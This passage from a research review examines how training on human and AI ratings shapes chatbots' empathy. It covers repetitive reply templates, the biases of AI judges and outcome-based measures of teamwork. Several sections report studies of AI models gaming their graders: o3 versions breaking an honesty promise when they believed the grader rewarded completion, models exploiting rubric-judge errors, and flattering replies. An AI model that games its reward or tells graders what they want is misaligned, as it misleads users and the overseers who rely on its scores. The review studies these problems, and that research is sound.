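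The models' replies were also much more alike than the people's. Between 88 and 92 percent of the models' replies began by paraphrasing the post and validating the writer's feelings, then moved on to advice or information, compared with 61 percent of the people's. A longer version of this pattern matched 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and covered most of the text in them. It also matched 60 to 83 percent of newer models' replies to a new set of posts.

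For the woman who lost the promotion, the template might produce a decent reply: "So the job went to the man you trained. Of course you're hurt. Try asking your manager what decided it." The template becomes a problem when the model keeps following it regardless of what she says next, which can't be seen from a single reply.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, therefore looked at whole conversations. They measured "stickiness", which is the chance that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the speaker's next turn:

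$$\text{stickiness} = P(\text{tactic in this turn} \mid \text{tactic in the previous turn})$$

Stickiness is the share of a supporter's tactics in one turn that reappear in their next turn. If a chatbot validates and advises, then validates and asks a question, its stickiness for that pair of turns is 0.5. Across 322 emotional-support conversations, stickiness was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Llama 2. It was 0.27 for human supporters in 50 other conversations. The models are several generations old, so their figures may not describe current chatbots.

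Part of the gap may reflect longer replies. In a later test from the same paper, people used an average of 2.0 of the ten tactics per turn, while Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, used 4.5. If both had chosen tactics at random, stickiness would have been 0.20 for the people and 0.45 for the model. It was actually 0.27 and 0.51, so both repeated tactics only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

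For the older models, Zhan and colleagues also compared how often a tactic appeared after a turn that used it and after a turn that did not. The difference was small for people and large for the models, which suggests that length alone does not explain the models' repetition. Some of the repetition may still have been appropriate, since a user who keeps asking for facts should keep getting them.

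In 69 of the conversations, people whose chatbot repeated itself more were less willing to use it again (correlation −0.29). This is weak evidence that repetition puts users off, because it was the only significant result of the eight the researchers tested.

#### Rewarding variety

Zhan and colleagues also tried to train the habit away. Their method, MINT, adds a reward for novelty to a reward for quality. The quality score comes from a reward model trained on more than 36,000 preference pairs from counselling dialogues. The novelty score measures how far the mix of tactics in a reply, *Q*, differs from the mix in the previous turn, *P*:

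$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q(k)\,\log\frac{Q(k)}{P(k)}$$

The researchers add 0.1 to each tactic's count to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the previous turn had one sentence of validation and one of advice. A reply with the same mix scores 0. If the reply keeps the validation but replaces the advice with a question, it scores 0.8. If it replaces both, it scores 1.6.

The researchers trained two small models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. An AI judge then scored the replies on a five-point scale that combined Kumar's six questions about good and bad listening.

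| | Empathy, 1.7B | Stickiness, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Stickiness, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for empathy | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing tactics already used | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Quality reward only | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Quality and novelty rewards (MINT) | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |

Compared with the simple prompt, MINT raised judged empathy by an average of 25.3 percent and cut stickiness by 26.3 percent on the larger model. It left stickiness unchanged on the smaller one. Most of the gain in empathy came from the quality reward, and novelty added only 0.05 to 0.12 points.

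The third row is the most direct evidence on whether rewards teach habits. Training with a reward learned from preferences between counselling replies raised the models' empathy scores but also made them more repetitive. The larger model's replies grew from 75 to 205 words and from 4.7 to 6.6 tactics, which is enough to explain the added repetition. The model had learned to put more into each reply, and both the reward model and the judge scored these fuller replies higher.

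MINT shows that a developer can correct such a habit once someone has identified and measured it. But variety can conflict with adapting to a person. If the woman needs comfort twice in a row, the novelty reward favours giving her something else the second time. The researchers also tried rewarding a wide range of tactics within each reply, and the larger model then used nearly nine of the ten tactics at once. It talked about itself far more, and its empathy score fell below the score for the simple prompt.

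In the test, the models wrote each reply as the next turn in an existing conversation between other people, so nobody responded to what they had written. The test therefore can't show whether MINT helps a model follow a person's changing needs.

### Working out what the grader wants

A model that works out what the grader wants, rather than acting from habit, will change its behaviour to match when the grader's preferences change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

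They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
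|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

What the documents said about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. The trend was similar but less consistent for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or company leaders, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

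This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it has learned about its grader. It is only indirect evidence about empathy, because the tests involved coding and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a model in ordinary chat might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, and reason about graders only in settings that resemble its training.

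If training on empathy ratings did have this effect, it would be hard to detect. A model that tracked the woman's needs and one that tracked the raters' preferences would write the same replies whenever raters preferred what she needed. Their replies would differ only when raters were wrong or when the second model detected no sign of being graded.

### The case that pleasing people is part of the skill

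Empathic communication aims to make someone feel understood, so even a formulaic reply that does this achieves part of the skill's purpose. Counsellors learn to paraphrase and validate because it works. On this view, the high ratings AI replies receive are evidence of skill, and calling the replies formulaic only describes the models' method.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared GPT-4's replies to personal stories with replies written by humans. In two of the experiments, the human writers were volunteers trained to answer a crisis line. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when they knew which replies were the AI's. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews with similar findings. In one, all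 19 comparisons favoured AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did.

The results are too consistent to dismiss the models' empathy as a trick that works on a few careless raters. But the experiments tested only a narrow part of the skill. The five crisis responders were used to talking on the telephone, but here they wrote single replies to strangers they could not question. The raters were outsiders, and the earlier evidence on recipients' ratings showed that outsiders are poor at judging how a reply felt to the person who received it.

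Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe a study that asked the recipients. AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, so at least some of the effect reaches recipients. But people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply, and when the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made them feel about equally heard.

The argument is convincing about comfort, but it doesn't extend to judgment. Cheng's live-chat participants were also recipients, discussing their own conflicts, and they gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to apologise. A skilled friend would make the woman with the resignation email feel heard, then ask her to wait until morning. If raters reward the first step but ignore or penalise the second, training on their ratings can produce a model that is good at comfort but bad at judgment.

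### How much the experiments establish

To show that ratings teach models to please rather than help, an experiment would have to train a model on ratings of social skill and then measure the skill another way. Each study covers part of this.

| Evidence | Training on ratings? | What it measured besides ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, along with other changes | Nothing systematic |
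| Cheng and colleagues | No training | Willingness to repair a conflict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No, imitation of warm replies | Factual errors |
| Zhan and colleagues, quality reward only | On preference pairs, through a reward model | Repetition of tactics |
| Højmark and colleagues | No, reinforcement learning focused on capabilities | Response to beliefs about the grader |

The experiments show that people can give higher ratings to a reply that leaves them less willing to repair a conflict, and that making a model warmer can make it less accurate. The claim that ordinary training on ratings produces these faults is an inference, but a reasonable one, because optimisation amplifies whatever errors raters share and OpenAI's account of its own failure fits the claim. The quality-only reward in Zhan's study comes closest to a direct test, but repetition is weak evidence that a model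 lacks a skill.

The stronger claim, that models learn to please raters *instead of* acquiring the skill, has less support. CollabLLM's users were more satisfied and finished their documents sooner, so a reward can improve ratings and usefulness together. A model may well learn to listen better and to flatter more in the same training run, because the same ratings reward both.

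## Do AI judges avoid the errors of human raters?

Most of the training methods described so far use rewards from AI judges, which cost far less than people and can score every reply a model writes. An AI judge also tends to give similar scores when it rates the same reply twice. But like people, AI judges differ in severity, show halo effects and share biases, and a model in training can find mistakes in a judge that barely show up in an ordinary test.

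### How AI judges score finished texts

The most thorough comparison of AI judges with human raters comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then had 12 AI judges from four companies score 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian national exam, and the rest were in English.

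On the Portuguese essays, the judges differed widely in severity, even though they were similar on the usual measure, correlation with the human scores, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. On a scale of 1,000 points, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. Two trained people marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. Updating a judge can also change its severity. One new version of Claude Sonnet scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than the previous version.

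As with human raters, a judge's severity matters less when training compares replies with each other. With GRPO, a judge that takes 20 points off every reply gives the same training signal as one that doesn't. Severity still matters if the reward depends on reaching a fixed score, or if a developer changes judges and compares the new scores with the old.

Asking a judge to score the same essay again made its scores steadier but not more accurate. One or two calls were enough for a reliability of 0.80. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from a trained marker's scores than a second trained marker was. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation in scores shows why repetition helps so little. After setting aside each judge's overall severity, a single score differs from the judges' consensus score for that essay by about 73 points. Averaging ten calls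 to the same judge reduces this only to about 60, because most of the difference recurs each time that judge scores the essay. Averaging one call to each of ten judges would reduce it to about 23.

Sunkavalli's results give no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained people, though Sunkavalli regards the question as open. A first comparison, in which the judges and people scored different essays, suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo. Sunkavalli then added a check on the same essays, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. When six of the cheaper judges scored each aspect of an essay in a separate call, the typical leftover correlation between aspects fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

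Rating hate speech is closer to judging social skill than grading essays is, because raters have to decide how a remark treats people. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated comments from the dataset that Kennedy and colleagues had analysed with the Rasch model. The language models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but set a much higher bar for calling a comment violent or dehumanising. They also agreed well with each other about violence, which hid the fact that the answer options for that question didn't work as an ordered scale.

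### Mistakes that judges share

The figures for ten judges make a panel look like an easy improvement, but averaging removes only the errors that judges don't have in common. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two classifiers, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The judges scored nine sets of texts that people had already rated, four of them dialogues. For the classifier Jev and three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the average weighted kappas on the dialogues were:

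| Dialogue set | Judges with each other | Judges with human ratings | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, single turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED, whole conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

An AI judge matched the human ratings about as well as another person did, which makes these judges attractive to developers. But the judges agreed with each other more than with people. Noise in the human ratings would produce some of that gap, but the judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On 84 answers where Jev was most confident and wrong, the three language models repeated its answer 96 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50 percent of the time. The human raters had disagreed on many of these answers, so some of the "mistakes" may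 be reasonable minority opinions. Even so, pooling the judges' verdicts never clearly beat the best single judge.

AI judges seem to weigh length differently than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how verbose a model was had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of its replies, compared with only 0.44 for people's ratings. People may have been judging whether the words were needed, which a word count doesn't measure.

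Judges can also overrate their own work, even when they only have to decide whether a reply meets each written criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas. Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, the bias shifted scores by up to about 10 points in 100, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points. The Llama models showed no such bias on HealthBench.

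Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, and stronger on negative criteria, which subtract points for a fault. Both details matter for empathy. The reference for HealthBench was a majority vote of five AI judges, so these figures measure disagreement with other AI judges, not with physicians.

If a judge gives a constant bonus to replies from its own model family, the bonus would cancel out in GRPO, because every reply in a group comes from the same model. The bias matters more when a developer uses the judge to show that the trained model beats its rivals. It could also harm training if the judge misses the faults that are common in its own replies.

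### What happens when a model trains against a judge

None of these tests used texts that had been optimised to please the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined what changes with such optimisation. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and an AI judge decided which ones an answer met.

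The researchers repeated the training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both judges' verdicts against a panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The strong judge's verdicts matched on 92 percent of the criteria in each field.

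To separate real improvement from exploitation, the researchers compared the model with its own earlier version every 25 training steps. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge had rejected at the previous check and now accepted:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

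Suppose a model learning to comfort the woman who lost the promotion gains credit on three criteria: validating her feelings (weight 5), mentioning something specific she said (weight 3) and asking an open question (weight 2). All three panel judges reject the credit for mentioning something specific, and two reject the credit for validation. The measure is conservative because it counts only unanimous rejections, so the rate is 3/10, or 30 percent.

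| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two-thirds or more of what the model newly got credit for was false by the panel's standard. The training judge's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, so they could not be used to detect the problem. Models two and four times the size showed the same climb in medicine. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

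The strong judge's 15 to 28 percent is harder to interpret. In a separate comparison, it matched human experts' verdicts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. This is less of a concern for the weak judge, which matched the experts less well and whose rate rose while the panel stayed the same. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

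#### How the judges went wrong

Another AI system described why the training judge had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into three kinds. The right-hand column gives invented examples of how each kind might look in an empathy rubric.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Possible example in empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | 36% | The criterion asks the reply to name her feeling and say why it fits. The reply only names it. |
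| Treats something unstated as if the reply had said it | 35% | The criterion asks for an invitation to say more. The reply says, "I'm here for you." |
| Accepts something on the right topic that isn't what the criterion asks for | 29% | The criterion asks the reply to acknowledge that she trained the colleague. The reply says that setbacks at work are hard. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model was producing more of what the judge already tended to accept, rather than finding new kinds of errors to exploit.

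#### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse answers if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained medical model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

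On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. A likely cause is that about 90 percent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer could be wrong or long-winded.

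The judges without the rubric were still told to score conciseness and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions probably widened the reversal. The loss of factual correctness is harder to attribute to them, because the trained model did make more incorrect claims.

### A judge won over in conversation

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, studied everyday conversation, which is very different from medical answers. They trained a small model (3 billion parameters) to predict what a person would say next, and used another copy of the same model as the judge. The judge scored whether each predicted line had the same meaning and contained the same information as what the person had said.

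The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model got worse at the task. It wrote long, over-accommodating lines, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, and asked unnecessary questions. Sometimes it repeated earlier lines word for word or offered several possible replies in brackets. In a blind comparison by two people of 100 of its lines with the real ones, the judge-trained models never won. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5 percent, and a model trained directly on the real lines reached 47 percent.

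Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers found too expensive to use in training.

They had also considered rewarding the speaker's intention and style, which are closer to social skill than information is. They dropped both because even Opus 4.5's scores had a correlation of only about 0.35 with people's, compared with more than 0.5 for meaning and information. Although they rewarded only what the judge could assess reasonably well, the model still exploited the judge.

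The model and judge were both very small by current standards, and the aim was to sound human rather than to comfort someone. But empathy rubrics also reward affirming what someone said and asking them questions. A judge that can't tell a useful question from a needless one would give both the same credit.

### What carries over to empathy

The judging mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found don't depend on medical knowledge. Criteria for empathy often have several parts and are vague enough for a judge to accept something that is merely on the right topic. But an exploitation rate for empathy would be harder to interpret. The reply "Oh no. After *you* trained him?" never states that the woman must feel betrayed, but it shows that the speaker has understood. A judge that gives credit for this unstated understanding may be right even if a stricter panel rejects the reply. Human experts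 also disagree about whether a reply shows understanding, so a panel's rejection would be weaker evidence of exploitation than it is for a medical fact.

The reversal caused by incomplete rubrics may depend more on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine, where two AI judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to one trained on a rubric. In general dialogue, the same judges preferred the untrained model only 24 and 45 percent of the time, and in writing almost never. This suggests that rubric training can improve a conversation overall. The evidence would be stronger with human judges, since the AI judges may share a bias toward fuller replies.

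The balance of strengths and faults in the rubric also matters. Three of Kumar's six questions about listening are about faults, so a reward built on all six puts far more weight on things to avoid than the medical rubrics did. None of the six covers the length of the reply or the soundness of its advice, so a model could start giving overlong replies and worse advice without losing points.

### Which flaws does training find first?

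Every judge has many flaws, and training exploits only some of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied which ones by planting known biases in a judge (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the bonus began to rise without the ordinary score.

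The model exploited the bias in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words around step 116, the format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. It never exploited the blessings on those tasks, but it did on health questions. Across the six runs, the model exploited the bias earlier when the favoured feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones at the start of training.

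That pattern is worrying for empathy training, although it comes from only six runs. Good listeners often say "That must hurt", so if a judge overrated the phrase, a model would quickly learn to exploit that flaw during training, and for a while it would seem to be learning to listen.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to predict which of a judge's errors a model will exploit first. They multiply how often the untrained model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose a chatbot opens 30 percent of its replies with a stock phrase, and the judge wrongly accepts the phrase 20 percent of the time. The product is 6 percent. If the chatbot also praises its own empathy in 0.1 percent of replies, and the judge wrongly accepts this 90 percent of the time, the product is 0.09 percent. The method therefore predicts that the chatbot will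 exploit the stock phrase first, even though the judge wrongly accepts it less often.

In the main experiments, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product in all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone predicted the right pattern in six. The researchers had taught the model the bad patterns beforehand, and because the tasks were mathematics problems, they could look up whether the judge was wrong. For empathy, a developer would need careful human verdicts to estimate the error rate. The prediction also covers only the first exploit, and in some runs another pattern later took over.

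### Stronger judges and better rubrics

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported remedy. It cut exploitation sharply in Mahmoud's experiments, and the tricks that worked on Gandhi's small judge were less effective on a large one. But a stronger judge can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that more expensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated most of the two classifiers' most confident errors.

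Adding negative criteria, such as "gives advice before she asks for it", addresses the gaps directly. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. For empathy, such criteria may do little because AI judges can miss the faults they are meant to penalize. The AI judges in Kumar's study matched the experts well on most questions but poorly on whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, and self-preference is worse on negative criteria.

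Another approach changes how the criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a simple sum lets a model make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easy ones. After training on summed criteria, a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage of the medical rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria for an appropriate answer fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

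The proposed fix puts criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets all of them. Suppose the woman has written her furious resignation email, and six criteria carry one point each:

- **Handling the email:** advise her to wait, say why, and offer to help redraft it.
- **Listening:** name her feeling, restate what happened, and ask a question.

One reply names her feeling, asks a question, offers to redraft the email and explains how managers usually react to such emails, but never advises her to wait. If the explanation counts as a reason, the reply meets four of the six criteria and scores 4 when they are simply added up. Another reply meets only the three criteria about the email and scores 3. When the criteria are grouped, the first reply scores 0 and the second still scores 3. In the medical experiment, combining grouping with a clause that cancels a group's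 credit when there is a serious failure raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

#### Rubrics that change during training

If the rubric stays fixed during training, a model can keep using any trick that raises its score. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the reward ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. It scores all the replies in a group on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. The table shows a stronger judge's scores, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from outside the training data.

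| | Best score during training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across three model sizes, dropout improved scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, with almost no overhead. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, training on the full rubric and stopping at the best point would have produced a better model than training to the end with dropout.

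The method works less well when criteria overlap. If "validates her feelings" and "shows understanding" both reward "That must hurt", dropping each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further. This version would suit empathy, where separate criteria often capture one general impression. No form of dropout helps if the judge scores longer replies higher on every criterion, because the remaining criteria will still reward length.

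Other methods rewrite the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial tests to find defects and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Either could add a criterion against stock phrases, but a person or system must first recognise them as a fault, which is the difficult part for empathy.

### Noticing exploitation in time

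A developer who can't prevent a model from exploiting its judge can still stop training before the exploitation does much damage. Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge from another company score the model every 20 steps. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every reply. If the stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, the developer has good reason to stop.

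Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. As the model learns to follow the rubric, its answers with and without the rubric should become more similar. In all four main runs, they were most similar within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weak judge, they stopped becoming more similar partway through training, although that judge's scores kept rising. The check relies on the rubric describing good answers, so it would not reveal that a model was learning to follow a bad rubric.

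Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. They can test this detector because they planted the biases themselves and know what it should find and roughly when. In ordinary training for empathy, nobody knows this. A detector might report that more and more replies begin with "That must hurt", but someone would still have to find out whether the people receiving them felt better understood.

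## Can results in the world replace ratings?

Another way to assess someone's social skill is to measure what happens to the people they deal with. If teams keep doing better than expected whenever a certain person joins, that person is probably good at working with others, even if no observer can explain how. Economists have used this idea to identify good team members, leaders and managers. It suits tacit skills because nobody has to recognise the skill, so a rater's fondness for a warm phrase or a confident tone can't distort the score. But one person's effect is often small compared with everything else that affects the result, so measuring it can take many trials.

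### How to find a good team player

Weidmann and Deming (2020), in *Team Players*, a paper that the journal *Econometrica* published in its final form in 2021, used a method with four steps:

1. Test everyone alone on several kinds of problem.
2. Assign people at random to one team after another, and have each team solve similar problems together.
3. Predict each team's score from its members' solo scores.
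4. Subtract the prediction from the team's actual score, and average this difference over all of a person's teams.

The prediction matters because a grandmaster would improve any chess team just by playing well. Anyone on a team could be responsible for a single good result, so repeating the assignment also matters.

Suppose Ana scores 50 when tested alone, and teams usually score the average of their members' solo scores. She works in three teams:

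| Team, with solo scores | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (50), Ben (60), Chloe (40) | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Ana (50), Dev (70), Ella (66) | 62 | 65 | +3 |
| Ana (50), Farid (40), Grace (42) | 44 | 47 | +3 |

Ana's teams scored an average of 4 points above their predictions. Ben shared in the first team's success, but if his other two teams fall short by 5 and 4 points, his average is −1. From the first team's result alone, nobody could tell which of them deserved the credit. Three teams are still very few, though. If luck typically moves a team's score up or down by 10 points, an average over three teams will typically be off by about 6 (10/√3), so Ana's 4 points could easily be luck.

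In the experiment, 255 people worked in teams of three, most of them in four different teams. They searched for the highest value of a hidden function, memorised words, pictures and stories, and completed visual patterns. A person one standard deviation above average as a team player raised a team's score by about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly 60 percent of the effect of a similar difference in solo skill. Weidmann and Deming simulated 5,000 random allocations of people to teams, and an effect this large appeared in about 3 percent of them.

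Good team players also did somewhat better on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people choose the word that best describes the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes (correlation 0.17). Team-player scores were noisy because each person was in only four teams. Noise lowers the correlation, so the real link may be stronger. Intelligence, personality, gender, age and education did not predict who was a good team player. In a further check, teams whose members had higher team-player scores did better on a new code-breaking task, but the difference could well have been due to chance (p = 0.16).

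The method can pick up effects that an observer would probably miss. In the memory task, most teams had each member study different material, so teammates couldn't help each other with the answers. People still remembered more when their teammates had scored higher on the eyes test. Weidmann and Deming suggest that good team players may get others to try harder, which a rater using a checklist of collaborative remarks might not have recorded.

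### Leading people and leading AI agents

Repeatedly bringing people together is expensive. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether AI agents could replace the human followers. Each of 249 people led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three GPT-4o agents, communicating by text.

The teams solved hidden-profile problems, in which each member holds clues that the others lack, so nobody can find the answer alone. For example, a team might have to identify a rare fish. One follower knows that it has no yellow spots, which rules out one of the five possible species, while another knows only an irrelevant fact about migration. The leader has to draw out the useful clues and then estimate how likely each answer is. A computer can score these estimates against the correct probabilities, so the result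 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the leader.

People who led AI agents well also tended to lead human teams well. The correlation between their average scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for measurement error:

$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{\text{observed correlation}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of test 1} \times \text{reliability of test 2}}}$$

The uncorrected figure of 0.67 and the corrected figure of 0.81 imply that each test has a reliability of about 0.83, since 0.67/0.83 is 0.81. The corrected figure estimates how closely the two abilities are related, but the uncorrected one better indicates how well someone's scores with six AI teams predict their scores with six human teams.

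Some of the correlation comes from being good at puzzles. After the researchers controlled for the leaders' typing speed, general problem-solving ability and solo scores on similar puzzles, the corrected correlation fell to 0.69 and the uncorrected one to 0.52. The solo test had only three puzzles, so it probably missed some differences in puzzle skill, and the correlation for leadership alone may be even lower.

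In both human and AI teams, successful leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but they didn't write significantly more words. Positive emotional language was more strongly associated with success in human teams than in AI teams. The AI version cost $23 per participant, and the human version cost $114.

Developers could try to train AI models this way, although the study did not. A model could practise leading AI agents and earn a reward for reaching the right answer, without a judge scoring it. However, the 0.81 comes from people who had not spent thousands of rounds learning what works on GPT-4o. A model in training might discover that the agents will list all their clues on command, while people might overlook some or resent the order. It would then get better at leading GPT-4o but not at leading people. It might also learn to show too little warmth,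 since warmth seems to matter less to AI followers.

### Do people who want to manage do it better?

Organisations often choose managers from those who put themselves forward. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, tested this practice with 555 people at the University of Essex. In about half the sessions, they gave the manager's role to the people who most wanted it, and in the rest they drew lots. Each of the 186 managers then led four teams of two workers in turn.

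The managers assigned numerical, spatial and verbal problems to the workers, tracked their progress and encouraged them. Each team's score was its result on the kind of problem it did worst on, so one brilliant member couldn't carry the rest. After allowing for everyone's skill at the problems, a manager one standard deviation above average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations.

Teams whose managers had wanted the job scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lot. The gap was about 0.10 with further controls, and it could be chance (p = 0.09). The experiment counts against the idea that managers who want the job are much better, but it doesn't establish that they are worse. Among the managers who had wanted the job, those who rated their own people skills higher tended to do worse on the eyes test (a correlation of −0.37).

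The eyes test did not predict success among managers chosen at random, although it had predicted who was a good team player. General problem-solving ability did predict the managers' success, as did a test of assigning fictional workers to tasks. Perhaps running a team takes different skills from working in one, or perhaps this task mostly rewarded good planning. A result measures whatever abilities it depends on, so a developer who wants to reward collaboration has to choose tasks that people can't do well without it.

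Weidmann and colleagues also looked for effects outside the laboratory. Among 73 participants with LinkedIn data, those who had managed better in the experiment had received more promotions per year. This check is partly circular, because promotions usually depend on a boss's judgment. Sales depend less on anyone's opinion. Researchers studying a South American grocery chain estimated that a store manager one standard deviation better than average raised annual sales by about 25 percent. But the chain had not assigned managers to stores at random, and sales figures don't show how the staff fared.

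#### How many teams does it take?

The experiment can show that managers matter without showing which managers are good. An effect of 0.22 standard deviations accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in team scores (0.22² is 0.048). If one team's result has a reliability of 0.05 as a measure of its manager, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.17 for the average of four teams. Reaching 0.8 would take 76 teams. *How Do You Find A Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used three rounds of results to predict the fourth. Its estimates of managers' and workers' contributions explained about 2 percent of the variation in team scores.

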